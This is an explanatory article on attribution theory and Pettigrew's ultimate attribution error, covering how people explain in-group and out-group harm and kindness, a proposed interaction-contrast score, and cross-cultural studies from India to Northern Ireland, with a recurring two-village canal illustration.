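# Intergroup hostile attribution and the ultimate attribution error

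## How people explain behaviour, and where groups come in

In 1979, the social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew described the ultimate attribution error, a pattern in how people explain the behaviour of groups other than their own. He claimed that prejudiced people attribute the harm another group does to what its members are like, but explain away its kindness. Intergroup hostile attribution is a related pattern, in which people see an intention to harm in another group's act although the intention is unclear. Both ideas come from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. Psychologists call the group that a person counts as their own the in-group, and any other group an out-group.

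Suppose two villages share a canal, and the upper village controls a gate that lets water through to the lower one. One night the flow to the lower village drops, and nobody knows why. Later, in a drought, the upper village opens the gate and water comes down. People in the lower village will want to explain both events, and whether they respond with a complaint, a night watch at the gate, or a gift at harvest depends a good deal on their explanation.

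### Character and circumstance

Attribution theory goes back to Fritz Heider. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, trace the idea to his doctoral thesis at Graz, which dealt with objects rather than people. Someone looking at a house says they see a house, not sunlight, although the light is what reaches the eye. Heider called this step from a signal back to its source "attribution". In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), he applied the idea to behaviour. When people see a neighbour act differently from one day to the next, they look for something steadier (a wish, an ability, a feeling, a trait) that explains the changes.

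People can explain an act with a dispositional attribution, which points to the actor's lasting character, ability or attitudes, or a situational attribution, which points to circumstances, pressure, chance or constraint. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare the task to judging why a balloon rises. An observer allows for the wind, which corresponds to the situation, and attributes any remaining lift to the gas inside, which corresponds to the actor's disposition. This split is cruder than everyday explanation, as later critics have complained, but most research on groups relies on it.

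If the wind alone would have lifted the balloon, its rise is no evidence of helium. Under the psychologist Harold Kelley's discounting principle, a perceiver likewise should not attribute an act to one cause when another plausible cause was present. Suppose a district official ordered the upper village to open its gate in the drought. The lower village then learns little about its neighbours' generosity, because an ungenerous village would have opened the gate too. If the official had ordered the gate shut and the upper village had opened it anyway, opening it would be much better evidence of goodwill.

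Kelley also worked out how a perceiver could use a record of past behaviour. *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) describes his model, which uses three kinds of information. Consistency is whether the actor repeatedly treats the same party this way. Distinctiveness is whether the actor treats only that party this way, and consensus is whether other actors do the same. If the upper village cuts the water every dry week, does it to neighbours on every side, and no other upstream village behaves like that, the record points to the upper village's character. If every upstream village in the valley cut its flow in the same week, the record points to the weather. The lower village has only one bad night to go on, so its people will fill the gap with what they already believe about the people upstream.

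### Cause, intention and character

Alicke and colleagues point out that Kelley's model leaves out the actor's intentions, on which blame largely depends. Someone who hears of a harmful event can ask who or what caused it, whether the actor intended it, and what it shows about the actor's lasting character. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In an example from Alicke and colleagues, a wedding guest named Ralph slips and knocks over the cake. He caused the damage but did not intend it. His fall is no evidence that he is vindictive, though it may be some evidence that he is clumsy.

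Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) argue that when perceivers face only an outcome, such as a broken window, they must establish that an agent caused it before they can properly blame anyone. The lower village is in this position. The canal bank may have slumped during the night without anyone upstream doing anything. The upper village's closeness to the trouble does not show that it was the cause. In the version of Heider's scheme given in the communication textbook A First Look, mere presence in the vicinity is the lowest of five grades and gives no reason to assign causality. However, people do not always settle cause before blame. Alicke and colleagues describe a line of research in which observers who already blame an actor go on to see that actor as more of a cause.

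Heider's own account centred on intention. He called it personal causality when a person brings something about on purpose. Everything else was impersonal causality, even when the cause lay inside a person, as when someone feels sad at the thought of a dead brother. Malle and Ickes argue that later researchers confused this distinction with the one between person and situation, and that intention then dropped out of the theory. To show why intention matters, Heider pointed out that when a stick strikes someone, it makes a real difference whether it "fell from a rotting tree or was hurled by an enemy" (quoted in Psychology Fanatic's *The Art of Interpretation*).

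People find intentions easily. In 1944 Heider and his student Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving geometric figures, and almost all of them described it in terms of love, hate, fights and reunions. Psychologists usually take this to mean that people project purposes onto anything that moves in the right way. Malle and Ickes are more cautious, because Heider had planned the film as a story about a bully who intrudes on a pair of lovers or friends, and the viewers may simply have understood that story. A drop in a canal's flow isn't planned to tell a story, so a villager who finds one in it has supplied it.

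A judgement of character goes furthest beyond the event, because it covers how people will act next month as well as what they did last night. In *Attributions as Behavior Explanations*, Malle (2003) warns that psychologists use the word "attribution" both for explaining an act and for inferring a trait from it. A villager who thinks that the people upstream shut the gate to fill their tanks has explained the drop but has not yet inferred any trait. The table shows how the judgements can combine, assuming that someone in the upper village did cause the drop.

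| Event | Explanation by character | Explanation by circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| The flow drops, and someone intended it | The upper villagers are greedy and take what they can | Their well had failed, and they shut the gate for a night to fill their tanks |
| The flow drops by accident | The upper villagers are careless and neglect the gate | A new gatekeeper, working in the dark in a storm, set the gate too low |
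| The upper village opens its gate in the drought | The upper villagers are generous | A district official ordered them to open it |

Greed and the failed well both explain the drop as deliberate, but only greed implies that the upper village will take the water whenever it can. Carelessness, like Ralph's clumsiness, is a lasting trait that involves no ill will. Shutting the gate on purpose is also different from meaning to hurt the people below. The villagers with the failed well intended to stop the water but may have regretted the effect. To see their act as hostile, someone must also believe that they wanted the lower village to suffer.

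Moral judgement draws on both cause and intention. Cushman (2008) asked how each contributes, and whether people judge the wrongness of an act and the punishment it deserves on different grounds. If they do, a farmer in the lower village could think the careless gatekeeper did nothing wicked and still want him to pay for the lost crop.

### Two biases in individuals

The fundamental attribution error, also called correspondence bias, is the tendency to infer lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. Ned Jones and Victor Harris found it in 1967, in an experiment that contradicted their prediction. They showed participants essays for or against Fidel Castro and told them either that the writer had chosen the side freely or that a debate coach had assigned it. Even when the side was assigned, participants inferred that the writer leaned the way the essay did,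 though much less strongly than when the choice was free. Lee Ross gave the tendency its better-known name in 1977, and by 1995 Gilbert and Malone could point to dozens of replications and extensions of the essay experiment. However, Alicke and colleagues call the tendency far from inevitable, and note that East Asians generally favour situational explanations more than Americans do. According to a textbook chapter, Macmillan's *The Fundamental Attribution Error*, people commit the error more often when a stranger acts badly, and allow more for the situation when they know the actor well. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) dispute that the classic essay results show faulty reasoning. The definition doesn't depend on the actor's group, so a person who made this error about good and bad behaviour alike would call the upper village greedy after the bad night and generous after the drought.

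Hostile attribution means assuming that someone intended harm when their intention is unclear. Researchers who study it in individuals have mostly tested children, using short stories in which another child causes a bad outcome for unclear reasons. For *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, an experimenter read children four such stories, about a ruined drawing or a toy that another child takes, and asked why the other child had done it. Coders classed only 15% of the answers as hostile and 58% as benign. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*, by Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues (2019), pooled 111 studies with 29,272 participants and found that children who assume hostile intent more often tend to be more aggressive. The strength of this link varied widely between studies, and Verhoef and colleagues concluded that it depends on how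 emotionally engaged the child is. *Hostile attributional bias and aggressive behavior in global context*, by Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015), provides better evidence on which comes first. It followed 1,299 children in nine countries for four years and gave each of them ten stories in the third year. A stronger hostile tendency predicted more chronic aggression even after Dodge and colleagues controlled for earlier aggression, though this doesn't show that changing the attributions would change the behaviour. A Brazilian birth cohort study, *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, found no such prediction in younger children. Just over two-thirds of its four-year-olds gave hostile readings, and those children were no more aggressive at six or seven. The researchers thought that hostile readings might be normal at that age, and that asking only whether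 the character was mean or not might have produced extra "mean" answers.

### From individuals to groups

These studies compare perceivers with one another, so they don't show whether the same perceiver sees more malice, or more bad character, when the actor belongs to an out-group. Gustav Ichheiser had something similar in mind when he wrote about the neglect of situations in 1949. In a passage that Gilbert and Malone reprint, he complained that the privileged had failed to understand the predicament of people living in "an invisible jail", and he thought this failure had helped bring about many of the events between the two world wars.

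Henri Tajfel's work at Bristol showed how little it takes to make people favour a group. A minimal group is one that an experimenter creates with an arbitrary label, so its members have no history together and no shared interest. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, used such groups to remove self-interest and existing hostility as reasons to discriminate. Their participants divided real rewards and penalties between members of the two groups and favoured their own. The participants were 14 and 15 years old, according to FORRT's open textbook chapter *Minimal Group Effect*. In one version, the label was a supposed shared taste for the same artist. According to the revision notes in Save My Exams' *Key Study*, the boys often chose the largest gap between the groups even when another choice would have brought more profit overall. Muzafer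 Sherif's earlier experiments at a holiday camp had set groups against each other in contests that one side had to lose. Tajfel and Turner (1979) concluded that such open conflict is often sufficient, but not necessary, for people to act as group members against an out-group.

Tajfel's participants handed out rewards and penalties but did not explain anyone's conduct. The experiments therefore show that a group label alone can produce favouritism, but they leave open whether it also biases explanations. The two villages also differ greatly from minimal groups, because the villagers remember each other as neighbours and have a real conflict over water. A lower villager who suspects the people upstream may be drawing on experience as well as loyalty. When a gatekeeper shuts a gate, the villagers can draw a conclusion about him or about everyone who lives above the gate, a choice that Ralph's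 fellow guests do not face.

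## What the ultimate attribution error claims

Pettigrew was interested in the villager who draws a conclusion about everyone above the gate. *The Ultimate Attribution Error* (1979) extended the account of prejudice in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), by the Harvard social psychologist Gordon Allport. Allport thought that prejudice grew out of the ordinary habit of sorting people into categories. He had also noticed that when someone does not fit a category, people protect the category by admitting that this person is an exception and thinking about everyone else in it as they did before. Allport called this re-fencing, and Pettigrew used attribution theory to describe the explanations that make it possible.

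### Two predictions

Most people are prone to the fundamental attribution error. Pettigrew added that a low opinion of another group strengthens or weakens this tendency, depending on the act. When a group member does something harmful, the act fits the perceiver's low opinion, so the perceiver takes it as a sign of what such people are like and may think the trait inborn. A kind act gives the perceiver a reason to think better of the group, but Pettigrew predicted that prejudiced people would explain it away, leaving their low opinion unchanged.

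Each prediction involves two comparisons. Prejudiced perceivers should explain an out-group member's act differently from the same act by an in-group member, and they should do so more than other people do. The predictions also depend on what the perceiver regards as harm or kindness. If a lower villager thinks the upper village opened its gate to flood her seedlings, she doesn't regard the act as kind, so the prediction that prejudiced perceivers explain away out-group kindness doesn't apply.

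Later writers often state the claim more broadly. Brown (1995), in *Prejudice*, applies it to group members in general and spells out how they judge their own side. They excuse its aggression as provoked and take its charity as proof of generosity. If Brown is right, most people in the lower village should show the pattern. Pettigrew expected it to be strongest among those who already despise the people upstream, so a weak result among villagers with no such feelings would be weaker evidence against his version than against Brown's. Pettigrew had only a few earlier experiments to draw on, and when the psychologist Miles Hewstone reviewed the evidence in 1990, he found limited support.

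### Four ways of explaining kindness away

Suppose the upper village's gatekeeper opens the gate during the drought, and a lower villager who dislikes the people upstream wonders why. Pettigrew listed four explanations that would let her keep disliking them. He arranged the explanations in a grid by whether the perceiver places the cause inside or outside the actor, and by how much control she thinks someone had over the act.

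| | Cause inside the gatekeeper | Cause outside the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Low control | Exceptional case: he happens to be a kind man, unlike the rest of them | Luck or special advantage: a storm in the hills had filled their tanks, so the water cost them nothing |
| High control | High motivation and effort: he knew what we think of his people and went out of his way to prove us wrong | Manipulable situation: we had threatened to complain, and the district official was coming to inspect the gate |

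All four explanations leave the upper village's reputation unchanged, but they lead to different expectations about the next drought. If the gatekeeper is an exception, the lower village should hope that he keeps his job. If the upper village was lucky with a storm, its neighbours can expect water only after another storm. A manipulable situation is one that somebody can change, so a villager who favours that explanation will want to keep threatening complaints.

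Attributing a good act to effort can explain it away, even though people usually admire effort. Finchilescu (1991), in *Social Identity Theory and Intergroup Attributions*, describes related work by the psychologist Bernard Weiner, who sorted explanations of success and failure by whether the cause lies inside the person, whether it lasts, and whether the person controls it. Ability and effort both lie inside the person, but ability lasts, while effort can lapse. A villager who says that the gatekeeper tried hard therefore gives him credit for one night without expecting much from him later. She can also suggest that kindness does not come naturally to his people, since he had to work at it.

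Pettigrew's grid leaves out Weiner's distinction between lasting and temporary causes. It also leaves out whether the rest of the group shares the cause, which the exceptional case depends on. "He is kind" and "they are kind" both put the cause inside the actor and outside anyone's control, but only "they are kind" improves the upper village's reputation.

*Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias* provides some direct evidence from a learning task with in-group and out-group members. When one out-group member behaved badly, participants tended to expect the same of the others, but they did not generalise good behaviour in the same way. With in-group members, they generalised good and bad behaviour about equally. We would expect this pattern if people treated kind out-group members as exceptions. However, the result concerns what participants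 expected of other members, and people may hold such expectations without having explained the original act.

Any of the four explanations may be correct. For example, the storm may really have filled the tanks. Pettigrew predicts that prejudiced perceivers will use these explanations more readily when an out-group member performs the kind act, so a single instance cannot show that anyone is biased.

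### When the pattern should be strongest

Pettigrew expected prejudice, above all, to magnify the pattern. He also expected it to grow when perceivers were aware of the group memberships involved, and when the groups had a history of intense conflict and thought especially badly of each other. A lower villager who buys seed from the gatekeeper at market may explain his behaviour as she would anyone's, but during a quarrel over water she is more likely to think of him as one of the upper villagers.

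Group membership can be hard to make salient in an experiment. Finchilescu gave Black and white adults in Durban short stories about what individual members of each group did, and ran a similar study with men and women. She expected people's explanations to depend on whether they saw the status difference between the groups as legitimate and stable. This was true when people explained inequality between the groups, but generally not when they explained an individual's behavior. She suggested that the stories might not have made readers think about groups, or that readers might have seen the characters as atypical of their groups. The second suggestion resembles the exceptional case, although she used it to explain why an expected effect did not appear.

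Unequal status may also weaken or reverse the bias. *Why are some countries rich and others poor?*, a paper on how people explain differences in national wealth, cites earlier research in which favouritism towards the in-group shrank or even reversed when the groups had unequal status. If the upper village is much richer, some lower villagers may think as well of it as its own residents do. Pettigrew's conditions concern hostility and awareness, and a perceiver can be well aware of belonging to a group without thinking highly of it.

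### Four cells

The ultimate attribution error is easy to confuse with several related ideas. A table with four cells for each idea, one for each combination of group and act, shows how they differ. Each cell gives the direction in which the idea predicts perceivers will lean.

| Idea | Out-group harm | In-group harm | Out-group kindness | In-group kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate attribution error | Character | Circumstance | Circumstance, or something peculiar to the actor | Character |
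| Fundamental attribution error | Character | Character | Character | Character |
| Self-serving bias, extended from oneself to one's group | No prediction | Circumstance | No prediction | Character |
| General in-group favouritism | Harsher judgement | Milder judgement | Less credit | More credit |
| Hostile attribution, applied to groups | More intention to harm | Less intention to harm | No prediction | No prediction |

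Brown derives Pettigrew's claim from the fundamental attribution error, but describes that error as a tendency to find internal causes for other people's behaviour and external causes for one's own. Finchilescu treats that tendency as a separate idea, the actor-observer difference. The distinction matters when the explanation is extended from individuals to groups. An actor-observer difference between the villages would lead the lower village to explain everything the upper village did, even its kind acts, by character, and everything it did itself by circumstance. Pettigrew's claim requires this pattern to reverse for kind acts.

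Self-serving bias means taking credit for one's successes and blaming circumstances for one's failures. *Exploring the Motivation Behind Discrimination and Stigmatization Related to COVID-19* calls the ultimate attribution error a collective version of this bias, and a textbook chapter from Lumen Learning uses "group-serving bias" as another name for the error. The comparison fits the in-group cells well but the out-group cells less well, because a person can protect their own reputation without having any view about why strangers are kind. The COVID-19 article also defines the error by only two cells, in-group harm and out-group kindness, and counts effort as a situational factor, whereas Pettigrew treated it as internal to the actor.

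In-group favouritism in general means thinking better of one's own group or treating it better. As in Tajfel's experiments, it need not involve explaining anyone's behaviour. A woman from the lower village might save the best festival seats for her neighbours while believing that both villages open and shut gates for the same reasons.

Hostile attribution concerns intention, so it can occur without any change in judgements of character. Someone may believe that the upper villagers cut off the water to hurt the people below, but only because a cruel landlord forced them to. This person sees hostile intent and explains it by circumstance. Researchers therefore cannot test Pettigrew's claim by asking only about intention, or measure hostile attribution by asking only about character and circumstance.

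### Putting a number on the pattern

The four cells can be combined into one score, the interaction contrast. Pettigrew did not propose it, and it serves here as an illustration. It uses the rate at which a perceiver gives a dispositional attribution in each cell, from 0 for never to 1 for always:

Interaction contrast = (out-group harm − in-group harm) − (out-group kindness − in-group kindness)

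Suppose a lower villager explains 0.7 of the upper village's harmful acts by character, but only 0.4 of her own village's. For kind acts, the rates are 0.3 for the upper village and 0.6 for her own. The difference for harm is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the difference for kindness is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Her score is the first difference minus the second, 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6. The highest possible score is 2, for someone who always explains out-group harm and in-group kindness by character and never explains in-group harm or out-group kindness that way. A negative score means the perceiver's explanations favour the out-group.

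Subtracting twice removes biases that have nothing to do with Pettigrew's claim. If the villager favours character explanations by the same amount in all four cells, this bias cancels out, so the fundamental attribution error alone gives a score of zero. A general habit of explaining kindness by character more often than harm also cancels out if she applies it equally to both villages. This is useful because the rates depend on how researchers ask the question. Finchilescu notes that the usual preference for internal causes became weaker when researchers replaced a single internal-to-external scale with two separate scales.

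Hunter and Stringer's (1999) *Attributional Bias and Identity in a Conflict Region* reports measured rates for all four cells (positive and negative acts by ingroup and outgroup members). The study tested 114 boys aged 14 and 15 at religiously segregated schools in Northern Ireland. Each boy read sixteen short episodes, four for each cell, and imagined that the actor was behaving towards him. In one episode a driver gave him a lift in the rain, and in another the driver splashed him with muddy water. The actor's name and school hinted at whether he was Protestant or Catholic. The boy then chose the likeliest of four explanations, two internal and two external.

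The next table lists the rates for four invented perceivers, followed by the boys' average rates. The first perceiver is the lower villager from the worked example.

| Perceiver | Out-group harm | In-group harm | Out-group kindness | In-group kindness | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager in the worked example | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Villager who favours her own village | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
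| Villager who disparages the upper village | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Villager who explains every out-group act by character | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Catholic boys | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Protestant boys | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

The Catholic boys' attributions for both harm and kindness differed in the direction Pettigrew predicted, and Hunter and Stringer found both differences statistically significant. The Protestant boys barely distinguished between the groups. Growing up in a region with a long conflict was therefore not enough to produce the pattern in both communities. Hunter and Stringer connect the difference with the lower status of Catholics in Northern Ireland at the time, though a comparison of two groups can't separate the effect of status from the effects of other differences between them.

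### What a single score hides

The first three villagers have the same score but different attitudes. The one who favours her own village excuses its harm and takes credit for its kindness, but explains half of the upper village's acts by character, whether they are good or bad. The one who disparages the upper village explains her own village's good and bad acts evenly, but attributes the upper village's harm to character more often than its kindness. Only the four cell values show this difference. It matters for improving relations between the villages, because correcting a flattering view of one's own village would address the first woman's bias but not the second's.

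Even the cell values need a baseline. A rate of 0.7 for out-group harm is high only if the villager would explain fewer of a neutral village's harmful acts by character. If she would use character to explain half of a neutral village's acts, good or bad, then in the worked example the upper village accounts for 0.4 of the contrast and her own village for 0.2. Without a baseline, researchers can say that she treats the villages differently, but not which one she treats unfairly. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (2019), a theoretical paper about how people judge the quality of groups, builds a standard into its definitions of favouritism, which means overestimating in-group members, and derogation, which means underestimating out-group members. In its model, an overconfident person always favours the in-group but may or may not derogate an out-group.

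The villager who explains every out-group act by character is a harder case, because her score of zero doesn't show whether she is fair. She scores zero because she explains her own village's harm and kindness by character equally often. (If she used character for 0.6 of its kindness and 0.4 of its harm, the score would be 0.2.) She may think that the upper villagers cut the water because they are greedy and opened the gate because they are schemers who want the lower village in their debt. Or she may think they are impulsive people who do good as readily as harm. The score is the same either way, because it measures only how often she mentions character, not what kind of character she has in mind.

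Pettigrew's list creates a related problem because two of its four ways of explaining kindness away, the exceptional case and high effort, place the cause inside the actor. Suppose the villager in the worked example explains another 0.4 of the upper village's kind acts by saying that the person responsible was unlike the rest. If researchers count these as explanations by character, her rate for out-group kindness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and the contrast falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so she appears less biased even though she explained those acts away.

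Hunter and Stringer faced this problem with the Protestant boys, who attributed Catholics' kindness to internal causes more often than they did Catholics' harm. Researchers usually read that as favouring the out-group, but Hunter and Stringer suggested that the boys might have regarded kind Catholics as special cases, which would preserve a low opinion of Catholics in general. They admitted that they reached this interpretation after seeing the results, and that dividing causes simply into internal and external could support opposite predictions. The boys also attributed Protestants' kindness to internal causes at nearly the same rate, 0.64 against 0.62, so these averages don't suggest that they thought kind Catholics were unusual.

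Almost no result could contradict Pettigrew if researchers may count an external explanation of out-group kindness as explaining it away and an internal one as treating the person as an exception. His grid partly addresses this problem because it ties each way of explaining away to a particular combination of cause and control. To use it, researchers would have to ask about both cause and control, and ask whether the perceiver expects the same behaviour from the rest of the group. Finchilescu avoided part of the problem by setting aside the division between internal and external causes. For each of her stories about an individual's behaviour, she offered four explanations, two favourable to the person and two unfavourable. If a villager explained the gatekeeper's kindness by calling him a schemer, her explanation would count as unfavourable even though it refers to his character.

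## Tests of the claim across groups and countries

In most tests of Pettigrew's claim, participants read short stories in which a member of their own group or another group does something kind or harmful, then say why that person did it. Taylor and Jaggi (1974) ran the best-known experiment five years before Pettigrew named the error. They asked Hindu clerks in India to explain good and bad behaviour by Hindu and Muslim characters. The clerks gave internal causes when a Hindu behaved well and external causes when a Hindu behaved badly, and they did the reverse for Muslims.

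All four cells came out as Pettigrew would predict. The interaction contrast must have been positive too, whatever the exact rates were. This is easier to see with its terms in a different order:

Interaction contrast = (out-group harm − out-group kindness) + (in-group kindness − in-group harm)

For the clerks, both differences were above zero.

Critics, including Pettigrew, pointed out faults in the design, and Finchilescu lists the main ones. The clerks did a task about stereotypes before they explained anything, which may have prompted them to think of Hindus and Muslims as types. For each story they had to choose one cause from a list of one internal and several external causes, so a clerk choosing at random would usually have picked an external cause. Random choices would lower the rate of internal explanations in all four cells, but they wouldn't make the clerks treat Hindus and Muslims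 differently, so the stereotype task is the more serious problem.

Taylor and Jaggi also had no Muslim participants. If Hindus and Muslims in the area both thought Hindus were more generous, Muslim clerks would have given the same answers as Hindu clerks, and the answers would reflect a shared stereotype rather than loyalty to one's own group. Researchers can only distinguish these two explanations by asking both groups.

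### Asking both sides

Miles Hewstone and Colleen Ward tested the claim in 1985 with Malays and Chinese, in one study in Malaysia and another in Singapore. According to Finchilescu's account, Malays in both countries gave more internal explanations for good acts by Malays than for good acts by Chinese people, and fewer for bad acts. Pettigrew had predicted both differences. Chinese participants in Malaysia, however, tended to explain Malays' behaviour more favourably than that of other Chinese people, and those in Singapore did not differentiate between the groups.

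If Hewstone and Ward had tested only Malays, they would have found the predicted pattern in both countries and might have taken it for a general rule. In Malaysia, both Malays and Chinese favoured Malays, as they would if the two groups held the same stereotypes. These results justify the worry about Taylor and Jaggi's one-sided sample, though they don't prove that the clerks were repeating a shared stereotype.

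Mann and Taylor had found something similar in Canada in 1974. French-Canadian and English-Canadian students both tended to give more internal explanations for good acts, and fewer for bad acts, when the actor was French-Canadian, so the English-Canadians favoured the out-group. English-Canadian students were also kinder to lower-class actors in their explanations, while French-Canadian students were kinder to middle-class ones.

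In the United States, Stephan (1977) gave stories to Anglo, Chicano and Black schoolchildren. Chicano and Black children explained the behaviour of their own group more favourably than the other children did, but Anglo children showed no such bias. Because Stephan analysed the answers separately for each group of characters, his results compare how different children explained the same characters' behaviour. They don't directly show whether children explained their own group's behaviour more favourably than that of other groups.

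### Explanations of real violence

Most of these stories describe minor acts. In the stories that Hunter and Stringer gave to schoolboys in Northern Ireland, a shop worker hands over too little change, or someone walks on after the reader has fallen off a bicycle. Hunter, Stringer and Watson studied much more serious acts in *Intergroup Violence and Intergroup Attributions* (1991). They showed 26 Catholics and 21 Protestants newsreel footage of two attacks, one by Protestants on mourners and the other by Catholics on a car carrying two plain-clothes soldiers. Participants explained the violence in their own words, and the researchers sorted the explanations into internal and external ones.

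Catholics and Protestants were both between two and a half and four times more likely to give internal causes for the other side's violence than for their own side's. Most of these internal explanations were unflattering. The two films showed different attacks, but that probably doesn't explain the result. If one attack had really owed more to the attackers' character, Catholics and Protestants would have tended to agree about which one it was, but each group singled out the attack by the other side. The study included no kind acts, so it supports only the part of Pettigrew's claim about harmful acts.

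Indonesian studies of violence found the same pattern for harm done by the out-group. Amarina, Hornsey and Gallois, in *Intergroup attribution bias in the context of extreme intergroup conflict*, asked 282 Indonesians to read a newspaper article about a violent incident in Ambon, a city where Christians and Muslims had fought. Both Christians and Muslims gave stronger dispositional explanations for the other group's violence than for their own group's. Only Christians also gave stronger situational explanations for their own group's violence than for the other group's.

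*Indonesian Civilians' Attributions for Anti-Chinese Violence During the May 1998 Riots* (2022), by Eunike Mutiara Himawan and colleagues, deals with riots that included looting, rape and murder and disproportionately harmed Chinese Indonesians. In an online survey, 134 Pribumi, members of the group whose people took part in the attacks, put more weight on external causes, while 101 Chinese Indonesians put more weight on causes inside the perpetrators. Pettigrew would expect this difference, but Pribumi explained only harm by their own group, and Chinese Indonesians explained only harm by the other group. Being a victim may be enough to make someone blame an attacker's character, even when both belong to the same group. Hunter, Stringer and Watson avoided this problem because each community in their study had both carried out and suffered an attack.

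Protestants showed a clear bias when they watched films of violence, but the Protestant schoolboys who read about lifts and puddles barely distinguished between the groups. Graver acts may produce more bias, or the films may have made group membership harder to ignore. Hunter and Stringer had avoided the words "Protestant" and "Catholic", which were sensitive in Northern Irish classrooms. Both explanations fit Pettigrew's predictions about when the error would be strongest, but the two samples differed in other ways, so comparing them can't settle which explanation is right.

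### Flattering one's own group or disparagement of the other

Away from violence, the evidence that people flatter their own group is better than the evidence that they disparage the other. Islam and Hewstone (1993), in *Intergroup Attributions and Affective Consequences in Majority and Minority Groups*, tested Muslims, who are the majority in Bangladesh, and Hindus, who are a minority there. Participants explained good and bad acts by members of both groups and then rated each cause on four scales:

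- Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the actor.
- Stability is whether it lasts.
- Controllability by others is whether other people could have changed it.
- Globality is whether it affects many parts of the actor's life or just this one.

For both positive and negative behaviour, Muslims and Hindus gave explanations that flattered their own group, but only Muslims also gave explanations that disparaged the other group.

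Islam and Hewstone then ran an experiment on crossed categories, in which another person can share one of the participant's group memberships but not a second. The bias among Muslims varied with the combination of shared and unshared memberships. This matters outside the laboratory because a stranger of another religion may also be a neighbour or a fellow citizen.

Khan and Liu (2008) closely followed Taylor and Jaggi's experiment but improved the sample by testing Hindus and Muslims in both India and Pakistan, so that each religion was the majority in one country and the minority in the other. The Indian sample had 91 Hindus and 57 Muslims, and the Pakistani sample had 107 Muslims and 38 Hindus. Participants explained hypothetical acts by in-group and out-group members. Khan and Liu found little support for the prediction that people attribute harmful acts to disposition more when an out-group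 member commits them than when an in-group member does. They found considerable but not complete support for the prediction that people attribute kind acts by out-group members to circumstances.

Overall, Khan and Liu's participants favoured their own group more than they derogated the other. The researchers also measured how warm and competent participants thought each group was. Participants' views of their own group statistically accounted for the biased explanations, but their views of the other group did not do so consistently.

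The results for harm seem to conflict. Catholics and Protestants attributed the other side's violence to internal causes, as did Christians and Muslims reading about Ambon, but Khan and Liu's participants hardly showed this pattern. This may be because people feel a need to explain a killing or a riot, and to defend their own side, that they don't feel about a hypothetical slight. No study has tested this by asking the same people to explain both mild and violent acts, with kind acts for comparison.

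### Hewstone's review

When Hewstone reviewed the evidence in 1990, he had 19 studies to work with. He sorted them by what participants had to explain. Some studies asked about good and bad acts, others about successes and failures, and the rest about differences between groups, such as why members of one group get better jobs. He found a recognisable pattern for each:

- People gave more internal explanations for good acts by their own group than for good acts by the other group, and fewer for bad acts.
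- People put the other group's failures down to lack of ability more than their own group's, and explained away its successes by luck, effort or an easy task.
- People preferred explanations of group differences that made their own group look better.

Hewstone still concluded that support for Pettigrew's claim was limited. According to Hunter and Stringer's summary of his findings, these biases are not universal, and a single study often found them on some measures but not others. For example, in Hewstone, Wagner and Machleit's 1989 study of school examinations, West German and Turkish adolescents explained success and failure by members of both groups, and they showed group bias only in how they used luck as an explanation.

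Finchilescu reviewed much of the same research a year after Hewstone and counted how often each bias appeared. A comparison in the table is usually one set of participants in one study. She counted marginal results along with clearly significant ones, so the figures show more support for the claim than a stricter count would.

| What participants explained | Favoured the in-group | Favoured the out-group |
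|---|---|---|
| Good acts | 6 of 10 comparisons | 2 of 10 |
| Bad acts | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Success, by ability | 6 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Failure, by lack of ability | 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Social circumstances, such as inequality between groups | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The bias was common for acts and for social circumstances, but for success and failure most comparisons showed either no difference or a preference for the out-group. Explanations of social circumstances gave the most consistent results. In Hong Kong, for example, students at a prestigious university and at a less prestigious one each preferred the explanations that flattered their own institution. But these explanations provide little evidence about Pettigrew's four cells, because they concern why a whole group is better or worse off rather than a particular person's kind or harmful act. Finchilescu also warned against treating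 them as mere vanity, because each question concerns a real political and economic situation, and one explanation may be closer to the truth than another.

Even where the studies of acts found a bias, it was usually milder than popular accounts suggest. Finchilescu noted that participants generally gave more internal explanations for good acts than for bad ones, whoever the actor was, and that group membership changed only the size of this gap. Taylor and Jaggi's clerks, who reversed the gap for Muslims, are an exception. Hunter and Stringer's schoolboys fit her description. Averaged over both communities, they chose internal causes for 60% of good acts and 48% of bad ones. The Catholic boys did show a bias, giving Protestants less credit for good acts than they gave Catholics, but even they chose internal causes slightly more often for Protestants' good acts than for Protestants' bad ones.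 This result is compatible with Pettigrew's predictions, which compare the same act across groups, but not with the stronger idea that people explain an out-group's good acts only by circumstances.

Most of the studies also left out prejudice, the part of the claim that Pettigrew cared about most. Testing it requires a measure of how participants feel about the other group. Greenberg and Rosenfield (1979) used such a measure to divide white participants into those high and low in ethnocentrism, and showed them videos of Black and white people succeeding or failing at a test of extrasensory perception. The highly ethnocentric participants attributed Black people's successes more to luck and less to ability than white people's, and Black people's failures more to lack of ability. Participants low in ethnocentrism did the opposite in each case.

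This result supports Pettigrew's version of the claim over the broader version that applies to everyone. It also suggests why other studies may have found so little. If Greenberg and Rosenfield had averaged all their participants together, the opposite biases would have partly cancelled out, and the average might have shown almost no bias. However, they studied success at a task rather than kindness or harm, and had no Black participants. Researchers have also paid little attention to Pettigrew's grid of four ways to explain kindness away, so there is little evidence about which ones people use.

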